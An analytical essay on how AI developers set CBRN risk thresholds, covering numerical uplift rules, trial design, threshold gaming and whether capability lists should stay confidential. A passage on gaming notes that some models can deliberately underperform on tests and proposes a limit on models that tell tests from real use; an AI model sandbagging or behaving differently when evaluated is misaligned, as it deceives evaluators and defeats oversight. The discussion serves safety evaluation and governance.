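xAI and OpenAI have published figures for the severity of harm, but neither states what probability of that harm it would accept. xAI sets a limit of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI uses much higher figures, defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Without an acceptable probability, a developer can't use these figures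 to decide whether to release a model, since almost any capable system has some tiny chance of contributing to a hundred deaths.

### How twelve frameworks score on numbers

SaferAI tried to measure how specific the companies have been. In an assessment first published in December 2025 and later revised, its researchers scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria they had adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One or two researchers made the initial judgements, and two others reviewed them for consistency. They considered only the frameworks, not research papers or reports on individual models.

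Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. One criterion is whether a company has set at least one numerical threshold for each risk, based on something it can measure before release. A company earns partial credit for naming a measurable test without specifying the score that would cross the threshold.

No company did well on this. Amazon, Anthropic, Magic and OpenAI scored 25%, G42, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI scored 10%, and Cohere, Meta, Naver and NVIDIA scored 0%. Meta had tied for the highest score on qualitative thresholds, with 50%, so companies that do better on one don't necessarily do better on the other. The main complaint was about undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift".

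These scores cover all of a company's risks together, so they don't rank companies on CBRN alone. The assessors' main example of a numerical threshold concerns AI that improves itself rather than weapons. OpenAI's policy refers to achieving a generation's worth of model improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The scores probably overstate how well companies do on CBRN, because none of the six main thresholds described in the previous section gives a number for how much help a model must provide.

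The assessment also found that a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. Copying wouldn't work for numerical thresholds, because the best score on that criterion was 25%, so some company would first have to do better than any has so far.

A high score doesn't prove that a company is safe, because the researchers checked whether commitments existed, not how good they were. They acknowledge that a company could score well with a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Some of the documents are now out of date, including the version of Anthropic's policy that the researchers assessed.

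The researchers leave open what frameworks are for. Vague wording may be appropriate if frameworks are mainly meant to help companies learn how to manage new risks, but it is a serious defect if they are meant to let outsiders hold companies to their promises. SaferAI concludes that current practice fits the first purpose better, even though new laws are increasingly based on the second.

### Twenty-five points, or halfway to an expert

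Raman and colleagues have proposed actual figures for CBRN. They distinguish three levels of effect: detectable, substantial and severe. A severe effect would bring a non-expert up to the level of a human expert. They want the cut-off at the substantial level, to leave a margin of safety, and they would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it did any one of the following at any relevant stage of an attack:

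- raised an attacker's estimated probability of success by at least 25 percentage points, assuming that the attacker tries;
- raised the accuracy, completeness or another important quality of a plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale;
- on other measures, took a non-expert at least halfway to an expert's level, provided that the gain was at least 10 points.

The 25-point figure has a precedent. Anthropic once used a 25-point increase in accuracy as a "yellow line", an early warning set below the "red line" at which a non-expert would reach expert level. Raman and colleagues would in effect make that early warning the limit.

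They also argue that the limit shouldn't be lower, because if any detectable uplift counted as intolerable, companies would have a reason to run insensitive tests that detected nothing. A gain that is detectable but not yet significant, such as their example of a 10% increase on a single measure, should instead lead to further investigation and more work on safeguards.

The figures are meant only as an illustration and are a reasonable starting point, but they can give odd results. On a test where non-experts score 40 and experts score 70, the halfway rule triggers at a gain of 15 points. If non-experts score 10 and experts score 90, it triggers at a gain of 40. The difference may reflect how the questions were written as much as how dangerous the model is.

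A more serious problem is that the rule for probability of success measures the increase in percentage points. A model that raised an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 10% would make success ten times as likely, but the nine-point increase would be well below the 25-point limit. This could be disastrous if many people made the attempt. A rule that also capped the relative increase would catch this case, but it might also be triggered by an increase from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand.

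### A published rule applied to a real model

In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, reported a large trial of a decision rule with a numerical cut-off fixed in advance (*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). They tested an unreleased model on all four CBRN domains. They argue that researchers should define the threshold before collecting data, so that nobody can rationalise the result afterwards.

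The researchers asked 527 participants with limited relevant training to write plans for fictional scenarios. One group had only public tools (the internet and an ordinary search engine). Another had the model from the start. A third planned with public tools on the first day, then revised the plans with the model on the second. The design separates *generative* uplift, where a model helps someone write a plan from scratch, from *revisionist* uplift, where it helps someone improve an existing plan. Each plan received four to six assessments from experts who didn't know which plans involved the model.

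The central rule requires a difference on at least one measure of plan quality that is statistically significant after correction for the large number of comparisons and is at least 10% of the measure's full range. Both conditions must hold for new plans and for revised ones. Gupta and colleagues added further criteria, including that experts rate at least 10% of a sample of the model's output as equivalent to expert instruction. They count a model as over the threshold only if it meets all of them.

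The model gave material uplift only in the radiological domain. Biology, which dominates the public debate, gave the least cause for concern. Yet the model passed the test for expert-level instruction in all four domains, with rates from 19% to 69%. A company relying on that test alone would have announced that its model exceeded the threshold in every domain, while a company that required a measurable improvement in what people produced would have announced this only for the radiological domain. The developers then added radiological safeguards, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it.

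The effect that Raman and colleagues at Berkeley propose to require is two and a half times the size of Amazon's, though both teams are trying to put a number on a "material" or "substantial" effect. A 15-point gain in the accuracy of both new and revised plans, if statistically significant, would satisfy Amazon's central rule but fall well short of Berkeley's. Fixing a number in advance evidently still requires judgement, but people have to exercise it earlier and in public, which is an improvement.

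The trial also has some weaknesses. Nobody carried out the plans, so the results depend on experts' opinions about what would have worked. The people who revised their plans had a second day as well as a model, and no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement might have come from the extra time. Gupta and colleagues also describe the radiological result in terms of new plans, without discussing how the revised plans met the other half of the rule. Outsiders can raise that question because the rule is public. They would have had nothing to check the result against if the paper had reported only that experts found the uplift "material".

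### If-then triggers for biological tools

People have also applied some of the same thinking to biological tools, a different kind of AI specialised for working with biological data. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives designing proteins and predicting viral mutations as examples of what they do. These tools are useful in drug discovery and other research, but people could also misuse them.

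RAND's *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., 2026), published in December 2026, sets out an "if-then" strategy that links specific hazardous capabilities to policy responses, including steps that governments can take before the capabilities arrive. It notes that no mechanism currently ties guardrails to particular advances in these tools, and that existing rules can't respond to a new hazard in near real time. The if-then approach appears to have support. Participants at a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* wanted to move from broad hypothetical scenarios to specific, measurable indicators, and they strongly supported thresholds with concrete triggers and predefined responses.

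Lee's proposal, like company safety frameworks, calls for deciding in advance, but numbers won't transfer easily between general-purpose models and specialised tools. A trial like Amazon's measures how much a general-purpose model helps a person with little training, so it is a poor way to assess a specialised tool whose users are mostly scientists and whose danger depends on the quality of its designs. Lee also addresses public and private decision-makers generally, whereas a safety framework binds only the company that wrote it.

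Raman and colleagues recommend testing whether a general-purpose model makes biological tools easier to use, because a chatbot and a design tool might each be below their own threshold but exceed a threshold when used together.

### Rare events and missing base rates

The lack of past cases makes risk thresholds hard to set, and it is also an argument against numerical thresholds in general. Raman and colleagues describe how the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated that an accidental release from a laboratory might cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. Critics contested even that range because it depended on so many assumptions.

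Amazon's trial had the same difficulty. One of its additional criteria compares the estimated chance that a plan would succeed with the record of past plots. For radiological weapons, three of the 42 recorded plots led to the use of a weapon, so the researchers set the threshold at 7%. One more such case would have raised it to more than 9%. None of the 42 plots caused a hundred casualties, so the researchers based the mass-casualty threshold on one incident with fifty.

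Strangely, the method also requires a model to be more capable before it counts as dangerous when attackers have succeeded more often with that type of weapon. Plotters had used chemical weapons in about 55% of recorded cases, so a chemical plan needed a 55% chance of weapon delivery to pass, compared with 7% for a radiological plan. The radiological plans passed with an average that would have failed the chemical test. The criterion also doesn't measure uplift, because it compares the plans with recorded cases and not with what the control group wrote.

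Supporters of numbers reply that researchers can run a trial to estimate how much a model improves people's performance without knowing how often attacks occur. This is a good reply, but it works better for test thresholds than for risk thresholds. Deciding whether an improvement of 10 points or 25 is too much still requires a base rate, because the answer depends on how many people would attempt an attack. Raman and colleagues accept this and argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

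SaferAI adds that a company can't avoid the problem by refusing to state a number. Whenever it decides its safeguards are sufficient, it accepts some level of risk, whether or not it writes that level down. A stated figure might be wrong by a factor of ten, but critics could then point out the error. This seems right, but it is a much stronger argument for publishing an estimate with its uncertainty than for adopting an automatic rule based on that estimate.

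### Scores as stand-ins for danger

Defenders of broad wording also object that test scores measure danger imperfectly and soon go out of date. Gupta and colleagues partly agree, since they expect researchers will have to recalibrate their scoring and thresholds as models improve.

Qualitative thresholds have this problem too. The experts who decide whether a model gives "significant" help are looking at much the same test results, and interpreting a proxy holistically doesn't make it more accurate. But experts can identify reasons to worry that the score missed. A company could keep that benefit while using a fixed number if it always applied stronger safeguards to models that exceed the number, and allowed for applying them to a model below it when experts are concerned.

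If a company kept to numbers fixed in advance, a badly designed test would lead it to restrict some harmless models, and it would have to wait until the next revision of its framework to correct the mistake. It could limit the damage by reviewing its numbers between models and publishing its reasons for each change. If it changed them while a model was awaiting release, it would lose most of the advantage of deciding in advance.

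### Gaming the number

Once a company has announced a cut-off, it has a reason to get results just below it. It could choose easier comparisons, put little effort into drawing out what the model can do, or run a small trial. Amazon's rule requires a statistically significant difference, and small trials often fail to find one even when the effect is real, so a company using the rule cynically could improve its chances of passing by recruiting fewer people.

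Raman and colleagues suggest that a developer could guard against the weakness of small trials by comparing the threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data), not just with the average. If a small trial finds a 15-point gain, with an interval from −3 to 33, the result isn't significant under Amazon's rule, so the model hasn't crossed the line. Under a 25-point limit applied to the upper end, the developer can't rule out that the model has crossed it and needs a larger trial. This is the numerical version of the precautionary rule that some companies have applied to doubtful cases, and it gives developers a reason to avoid weak tests.

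The model might also distort the result by deliberately underperforming, which researchers have shown some models can do. Raman and colleagues tentatively propose a numerical limit for this too. If a model could tell tests from real use at least 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, they would treat it as an intolerable risk unless there was strong evidence that it was well behaved. They admit that a sufficiently deceptive model might stay under the limit by answering at random.

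Evaluators can publish the cut-off but keep the questions secret, so that developers can't train a model to do well on a known test. The public would learn that the limit was 25 points, but not which tasks it applied to. This secrecy also gives would-be attackers very little information. However, outsiders would have to trust that the tasks were the right ones, and a precise limit on an irrelevant test could be worse than a limit described in openly vague terms.

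## The case for keeping capability lists confidential

Developers have reason to keep a capability list secret because an attacker might learn something from it, whereas evaluators keep their test questions secret mainly to protect the test.

The published threshold gives an attacker almost no useful information. Anybody who wants a biological weapon already knows that expert help would be valuable and that AI companies don't want to provide it. A reader of a more precise list could learn which obstacles experts think matter most, out of the many that defeat people who try. The reader could also learn which kinds of help the developer thinks a model can give, or soon will. Both would help an attacker decide where to spend time.

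Anthropic calls its list sensitive in a footnote but doesn't make this argument there. Meta comes closer to giving a reason. Its framework includes a few general examples of the abilities that would worry it, such as graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry. Meta holds back the full set, and the steps within each threat scenario, while it works out "how to balance transparency and security". OpenAI maintains a threat model (an account of who might cause severe harm and how) for each area of risk it tracks, and bases its thresholds on it. It is therefore probably normal for some of the detail behind a published threshold to stay unpublished, although Anthropic is unusual in calling that detail a list.

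Outsiders don't know what is on these lists, so the case for secrecy has to rest on what a list of this kind could reveal.

### Information hazards and attention hazards

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The obvious examples are specific data, such as the blueprint of a nuclear weapon, but a general idea can be enough for someone able to work out the details. Even knowing that something is possible can sometimes help someone cause harm.

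Drawing attention to an especially potent idea can increase risk even if the idea is already in the open literature, which Bostrom calls an *attention hazard*. There are many ways to do harm, and an adversary has to find out which is most likely to work. Suppose that 200 lines of work look promising to a beginner but only ten are worth pursuing. Somebody who names the ten has ruled out 95% of the options for the adversary, even if all the facts about them were already public.

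A capability list names abilities and topics, so its main danger is probably that it shows an enemy where to focus. Bostrom argues that the better defenders get at concentrating on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions would be to an enemy. A careful list would therefore do more damage in the wrong hands than a careless one. But outsiders have most reason to inspect a careless list, and they can't tell which sort a company has without seeing it.

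Bostrom catalogued hazards and expressly didn't weigh them against the benefits of openness. Lewis, Millett and colleagues began to weigh them for biology in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018). They observe that many dangerous projects need several pieces of information. The hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to publish, because it saves a bad actor the most work. It might be a practical skill that scientists seldom write down rather than an experimental result. Experts who draw up a capability list are probably judging which pieces are hard to find.

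How hazardous a piece is also depends on who might misuse it. If the likely attackers are a few sophisticated groups, sharing something easy to discover does little harm, because they already know it or soon will. If the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, publicising even an easy insight can be risky, since many of them would never have reached it alone. The main CBRN thresholds concern people with limited training, which is a reason for special care with the capability list behind those thresholds. The puzzle argument is instead a reason for more care with the higher thresholds for expert teams, whose missing pieces are presumably the rarest. Lewis and colleagues recommend settling such conflicts case by case, by asking how much the information helps good and bad actors.

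They also give two historical examples in which attention alone seems to have done harm. When states publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that Western powers thought the weapons useful, and developed its own. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological programme. These examples are the best evidence in either paper that attention hazards are real. But nobody had published a detailed list in either case. Governments had only expressed a general fear, much as an AI company does when it publishes a CBRN threshold. If the same pattern holds for AI, developers have already created some of the attention hazard by publishing thresholds, and keeping the list secret can only limit the rest.

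Lewis and colleagues usually recommend caution when people are unsure how hazardous something is, because underestimating the hazard does more harm than overestimating it. A company that keeps a list confidential can also publish it later, but it can't withdraw a list that attackers have read.

A developer might not be entirely free to publish its list. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or publish the results, may inadvertently break national security laws or treaties such as the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions. Much of the relevant data is also classified, particularly data on how states use AI. A company that drew up its list with help from officials could be bound by their rules.

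### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) gives the most detailed guidance on what to withhold. It covers information from biological safety tests but has no separate entry for capability lists. The Forum based it on discussions with experts and describes it as preliminary thinking across its member firms. Its general rule is to share information with a wider audience only when there is high confidence that doing so won't create an information or attention hazard.

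| Tier | Who may see the information | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question, scientific field, broad methods, participants' background, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | Fully specified threat models\*, in-depth methods, detailed interpretation of results\*, and how testers enhanced the model\* |
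| 3. Private | The developer and others who need the information for a decision, such as an evaluator or a national security agency | Specific weaknesses in a model\*, training data and private datasets |

\* The tier may depend on the results.

Even the public tier leaves out some details. The Forum wants a benchmark report to include one example question with anything hazardous removed, such as the name of a virus. The report should give the general field, but some groups may prefer to withhold the sub-field.

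A capability list most resembles a fully specified threat model. Meta, for instance, works out how a catastrophe might happen, then identifies the abilities a model would need to contribute to it. Anyone with the complete list could probably reconstruct a fair amount of the reasoning behind it.

The Forum puts fully specified threat models in the middle tier because experts need the detail for technical discussion, but broader disclosure carries risks. A company that shared its threat model with no one would get no help finding gaps in it. The Forum makes an exception for threats of very high magnitude, which it says should remain "mostly private" even from trusted networks.

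Anthropic's plan for its list, announced five months before the tiers, fits the middle tier well because the intended readers were AI safety institutes and the Forum. The exception complicates that plan because Anthropic's policy deals with catastrophic risks. The parts of the list that would benefit most from a second opinion may be those it should share least under the Forum's guidance.

### When the results change the tier

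The asterisks are there because information under a heading such as "models tested" can vary in how dangerous it is. Normally a report should name the models so that other researchers can interpret the findings or repeat the work. But if the tests show that a model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk, naming it would direct attackers to it. The Forum would withhold the name in that case, although it is less strict about models that are already publicly available.

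Information can also become safer to share. A developer might tell more people about a weakness after fixing it, or after a set period such as twelve months. Before then, it could tell trusted networks that a model can be exploited without revealing which model or how.

One drawback of this flexibility is that attentive readers can guess a new model is dangerous if the company withholds the kind of detail it published about weaker models. Under the Forum's guidance, a company whose model has crossed a threshold may keep most of the potentially harmful information private but would still publish the overall level of risk. This partly solves the problem, because readers who already know that a model is high-risk learn little more from the missing detail.

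Some of the experts the Forum consulted want more openness when a developer makes an *inability claim*, an argument that a model is safe because it lacks a certain ability. They argue that the details are less likely to help anyone do harm if the evaluator has already checked that the ability is absent, and that outsiders need those details to judge whether the claim is true.

The second reason seems especially strong, because a developer that claims inability is usually asking to be excused from stronger safeguards. If its tests were too lenient, it could release a dangerous model without them. A developer that admits its model has crossed the threshold has accepted the extra duties, so outsiders have less need to check that judgement.

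The argument applies better to test results than to capability lists. Publishing a harmless model's low scores reveals little, but publishing a list of feared abilities can be harmful even if today's model lacks them. The developer will presumably use much the same list for next year's model, and a rival's model may already have some of those abilities.

The Forum acknowledges that experts disagree about several of these boundaries. Many wanted developers to publish how they enhance a model for testing, for example by giving it tools or extra training, but there wasn't enough consensus to put this in the public tier. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing *more* dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share.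 Governments may also need to be careful about what they share with one another. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025) places detailed evaluation methods in a "gray area" because sharing them would let more institutes run tests but could help malicious actors if the methods leaked.

### The lists that experts do publish

Governments openly publish lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the Australia Group's export-control list and the US Select Agent List. Lewis and colleagues explain why publishing lists works less well for information than for materials.

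They agree that regulated activities need clear boundaries, and a government can set one by naming an organism. But no "bright lines" separate biological information that could only do harm from everything else. Much biological information is useful for both medicine and weapons, and new findings often build on work that anyone can read. They would use existing lists as prompts for extra caution, and point out that hazardous work outside the official categories is easy to imagine. So nobody should expect a capability list to be complete, but this doesn't by itself show that a developer should keep one confidential.

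Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, have nevertheless published a classification of hazardous information. It sorts pathogen data into five levels by how much they expect the data to help someone train an AI model with dangerous abilities. The lowest level, which covers the vast majority of biological data, would have no restrictions. They want an independent board to turn the levels into clear, objective rules, because past policies left scientists to apply vague standards such as what they could "reasonably anticipate" from an experiment.

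These rules have to be public because scientists can't follow a classification they aren't allowed to read. A capability list is different because it binds only the company that wrote it, and the staff who need it can see it. Still, Bloomfield and colleagues published their categories even though they take the danger very seriously. They also cite earlier published research that proposes "capabilities of concern" for biological AI models. Anthropic uses the same phrase for the contents of its confidential list.

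### If much of the material is already public

That overlap supports the objection that if academics can publish capabilities of concern in a journal, a company may protect very little by keeping its own list confidential.

Bostrom replies that further discussion can make a public idea more prominent and so more dangerous. This is true, but it could justify secrecy about almost anything. Lewis and colleagues suggest a more useful test, which is whether the information adds significantly to a person's capacity to do harm, beyond what is already widely available. A company's list might add that much even if every item on it was already public, because the company has tested its own models and knows which fears turned out to be realistic. Or the list might closely match the published research, in which case releasing it would add little, but outsiders can't compare the two.

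Secrecy also risks attracting the attention it is supposed to prevent. An adversary who discovers that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Lewis and colleagues warn that trying to suppress information late can be counterproductive. In 2011, two research groups made a lethal bird flu virus more transmissible between mammals in the laboratory. An American advisory board recommended against publishing the work. A long international dispute followed, and the work became one of the best-known cases of research that could be misused. A public dispute like this shows bad actors which approaches experts consider dangerous.

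Anthropic has probably avoided most of this problem by revealing that it had a list but not what was on it. A reader of the footnote learns only that experts worry about weapons, which is unsurprising. A partial leak would be much worse, because secrecy would make the leaked items more appealing. Such a leak becomes more likely as a company shares its list with more people.

### Weak reasoning and commercial interests

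A more serious objection is that secrecy can hide bad judgement as well as dangerous knowledge. A company could leave an important ability off its list because its experts overlooked it, or because including it would delay a profitable model, and the public could not tell from the footnote that anything was missing.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They note that developers' reports often lack basic information about how tests were run. Some reports have given results only for models with safeguards switched on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around the safeguards.

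They also point to other industries. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years, while patients kept taking it. Tobacco companies used flawed research and selective funding to promote smoking as safe. These cases show that firms with money at stake have misused their control over safety evidence, and that outsiders can take years to find out. They are not evidence that an AI company has tampered with a capability list.

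The current rules also allow commercial secrecy. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) let companies withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Meta redacts its reports on new models to protect trade secrets or where legally appropriate. A test may belong in the Forum's middle tier either because it contains hazardous knowledge or because a company paid to develop it.

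Bostrom treats the loss of intellectual property as a separate hazard, in which the harm falls on the firm that owned the information. Companies should make the same distinction. If a firm only calls a list "sensitive", readers can't tell whether publishing it would endanger the public or merely help competitors. The firm could say which without revealing any items. Meta has partly committed to this by promising to explain its redactions as far as it can without creating undue risk.

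The main published reply to the charge of hiding weak evidence is to have a third party review it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer omit hazardous details from its public report, give them to an independent third party such as an AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. Readers would then have more than the company's word, although they would have to trust the third party's competence and independence. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that disclosing internal evaluations helps outsiders verify safety claims but increases security risks and the company's workload.

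Some scrutiny can happen inside a company. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to give ordinary staff summaries of its capability reports with highly sensitive information removed. A smaller group would see nearly complete versions and could raise technical concerns, and staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously. This is better than leaving everything to a few executives, but the policy doesn't specify whether the smaller group would see the capability list itself, and its members would still work for the company whose judgement they were checking. Bloomfield and colleagues make a similar complaint about biological research. They think self-regulation has given too much authority to people who aren't objective enough about the risks, and they want a neutral arbiter to enforce the rules for pathogen data.

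### What defenders lose

Secrecy can also keep information from people who would use it to protect others. Lewis and colleagues describe a case from 2013, when researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise. The journal agreed to publish the findings without the genetic sequence because no treatment existed. But withholding the sequence also severely limited how many research groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original claims about the sequence and the antitoxins.

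The researchers had acted responsibly by the standards of their field, but their caution delayed the discovery that the threat was smaller than they thought. A company that keeps its capability list confidential could make the same mistake. It might restrict useful scientific work for years because of an ability that outside specialists would have recognised as harmless, or miss a dangerous one that they would have thought obvious.

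Lewis and colleagues don't conclude that openness is always better. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus could kill vaccinated mice. Some experts thought the paper should never have been published, because somebody might try something similar with smallpox. Others thought it was useful because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues distinguish this case from the toxin case mainly by how bad the worst outcome could be. The toxin might have become a new terrorist weapon, but vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation, so publishing the mousepox result needed a much stronger justification. By that reasoning, a developer could be fairly open about the less severe items on its capability list and keep the rest secret.

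Secrecy also makes the danger harder to study. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, information hazards, legal limits and classification have left an evidence gap that adds to the substantial uncertainty about how much AI increases chemical and biological risks. Researchers use harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, as substitutes for dangerous ones. Without a capability list for comparison, other scientists can't easily tell whether these tasks resemble the abilities that worry developers.

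The usual answer is to share the information with only some people. Lewis and colleagues recommend looking for options between complete openness and complete secrecy, such as verifying who gets access, and choosing whichever most disadvantages bad actors. The Forum's middle tier is one such option, but it will help defenders only if it includes the right ones. A university vaccine researcher might find parts of a capability list as useful as a rival AI company would. The Forum's guidance allows for trusted members of the research community. Anthropic's footnote doesn't mention them, though its wording leaves room for other recipients.

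## The case for sharing lists with AI safety institutes and industry bodies

Sharing a capability list with a few chosen organisations allows outside criticism without making the list public, and most people who write about the problem favour some version of this.

The best argument for sharing with governments is that they know things about weapons that companies can't find out, because much of what states have learned about weapons programmes, and about the people who have tried to start them, is classified. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic's national security policy lead, Marina Favaro, credited the US government with "unique expertise" for evaluating certain national security risks. A senior official at the government's nuclear weapons agency said the same of the agency.

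Sharing lists with other developers has a different purpose, which is to make companies' safety claims comparable. Two companies can both say their models are below the threshold after testing for different abilities. A common list would fix that, but it would also give every company the same blind spots. Companies would probably learn more by drawing up their lists separately and then comparing them than by adopting a single list at the start.

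A danger that one company finds may also exist in another's model, since developers train on much of the same public text with similar methods. Abilities can also pass more directly between models through distillation, which Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, described to a US congressional subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher", and the student picks up the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards. Meserole was talking mainly about hacking, but the mechanism isn't specific to it.

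These reasons come mostly from developers, their industry body and government officials, who would also hold the information. Outside analysts tend to support restricted sharing for different reasons. Lewis and colleagues wanted options between openness and secrecy because of information hazards, and McCaslin and colleagues wanted an independent third party to see what the public can't. Because a rival AI company is not an independent third party, the outside arguments are much stronger for sharing with institutes than for sharing with the Forum.

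### What the Forum's members signed

The Frontier Model Forum announced on 28 March 2025 that all six of its member firms had signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with the firms' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

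The agreement covers three kinds of information. *Vulnerabilities* are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a way to make it ignore its restrictions. *Threats* are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, and this category includes information about who might be behind them. *Capabilities of concern* are abilities of advanced AI that could cause large-scale harm to society. The Forum's examples are abilities related to offensive hacking, acting autonomously and developing CBRN threats.

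The agreement therefore seems to cover Anthropic's confidential list of "capabilities of concern". But the definition is broad enough to cover two very different disclosures. A company might share a list of abilities that would worry it in any model. Such a list changes slowly and reveals little about the company's products. Or it might warn the others that a particular unreleased model already has one of those abilities, which is urgent and reveals to competitors how far along the company is. The Forum's public descriptions don't separate the two, so outsiders can't tell whether the members have agreed to exchange lists, test results or both.

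The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) made more of the terms public in May 2026. A member may use what it receives only for nine safety or security purposes, including designing evaluations and improving safeguards. It may also use the information to shape its internal policies and governance frameworks, so one company could lower its own threshold after seeing another's list. A member is not allowed to use the information to build a more capable product. That restriction is presumably hard to police, because engineers who learn what a rival's model can do will remember it when they work on their own.

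The Forum's descriptions of the agreement leave out some terms that matter for a capability list, including whether a member may pass another member's information to a government and what happens to a member that misuses it. Because the agreement is voluntary, a company can sign it and share very little. The Forum reports that members have shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, and a later section considers how much that amounts to.

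The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow. It thinks a vague mandate can overwhelm recipients with material that lacks context, and can leave no one responsible for acting on important information. Anthropic's footnote is open to the second criticism. If an institute only files a list away, the developer has taken on some risk of a leak without any benefit.

### Sharing is not reporting

Much of the May 2026 brief distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and happens before anything has gone wrong. Reporting starts with a specific event that meets a legal or agreed definition, and the information usually goes only from the company to an authority. The Frontier Model Forum has given itself a role only in sharing, and two days after the brief came out it told a government workshop that it was not involved in mandatory reporting.

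A company may discover in testing that an unreleased model is much better than expected at something on its capability list. Under many definitions this is not a reportable incident, because nobody has misused the model, but other developers and government testers would still want to know. The Forum argues that voluntary channels suit this kind of early warning better than a reporting law, because a law broad enough to catch every worrying signal would produce too many reports to read.

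Capability lists also cover what might go wrong, so a law that only required companies to report incidents would not make them disclose these lists.

The Forum wants legal protection for companies that share, because it thinks they will stop if they expect to be fined, sued or put at a competitive disadvantage for what they disclose. In its brief, the Forum mostly leaves the form of the protection open, but it is firm that taking part in a sharing scheme shouldn't by itself trigger a duty to report. Meserole was a little more specific in June, when he asked for guidance on what security information companies may exchange under antitrust and export control law, and on when sensitive material that a company volunteers to a government agency could become public. US agencies have to answer freedom-of-information requests, subject to exemptions, so a company would reasonably want to know in advance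 whether an exemption covers its list.

Most of this seems fair. A company that volunteers a list of capabilities it fears has done nothing wrong, and penalising it would discourage others from sharing. But although sharing shouldn't create a duty to report, it shouldn't remove an existing one either. If a model had contributed to an attack, its developer shouldn't be able to escape an investigation because it told the Forum first. The Forum doesn't ask for that, but its members would benefit from generous protections, and the brief devotes far more space to the harm done by broad reporting duties than to the harm done by narrow ones.

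### The nuclear indicator list

The most detailed public example of a shared list comes from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear stockpile. The NNSA gave the list to Anthropic, which had planned in its footnote to share lists in the other direction.

NNSA staff began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, meaning they tried to make it misbehave to find its weaknesses. They later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, citing their sensitivity, but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

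After a year of testing, Anthropic and the NNSA started to build a safeguard. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that the agency had given it a list of nuclear risk indicators, meant to distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA had prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, so they could act on the agency's judgement without access to the secrets behind it.

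Anthropic's staff turned the indicators into a *classifier*, an AI system that sorts content into categories. The NNSA couldn't share classified material to test it, and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, so they tested it on synthetic data. Anthropic generated a test set from example prompts that the NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the set at more than 300 prompts. Anthropic ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether they matched the intended labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

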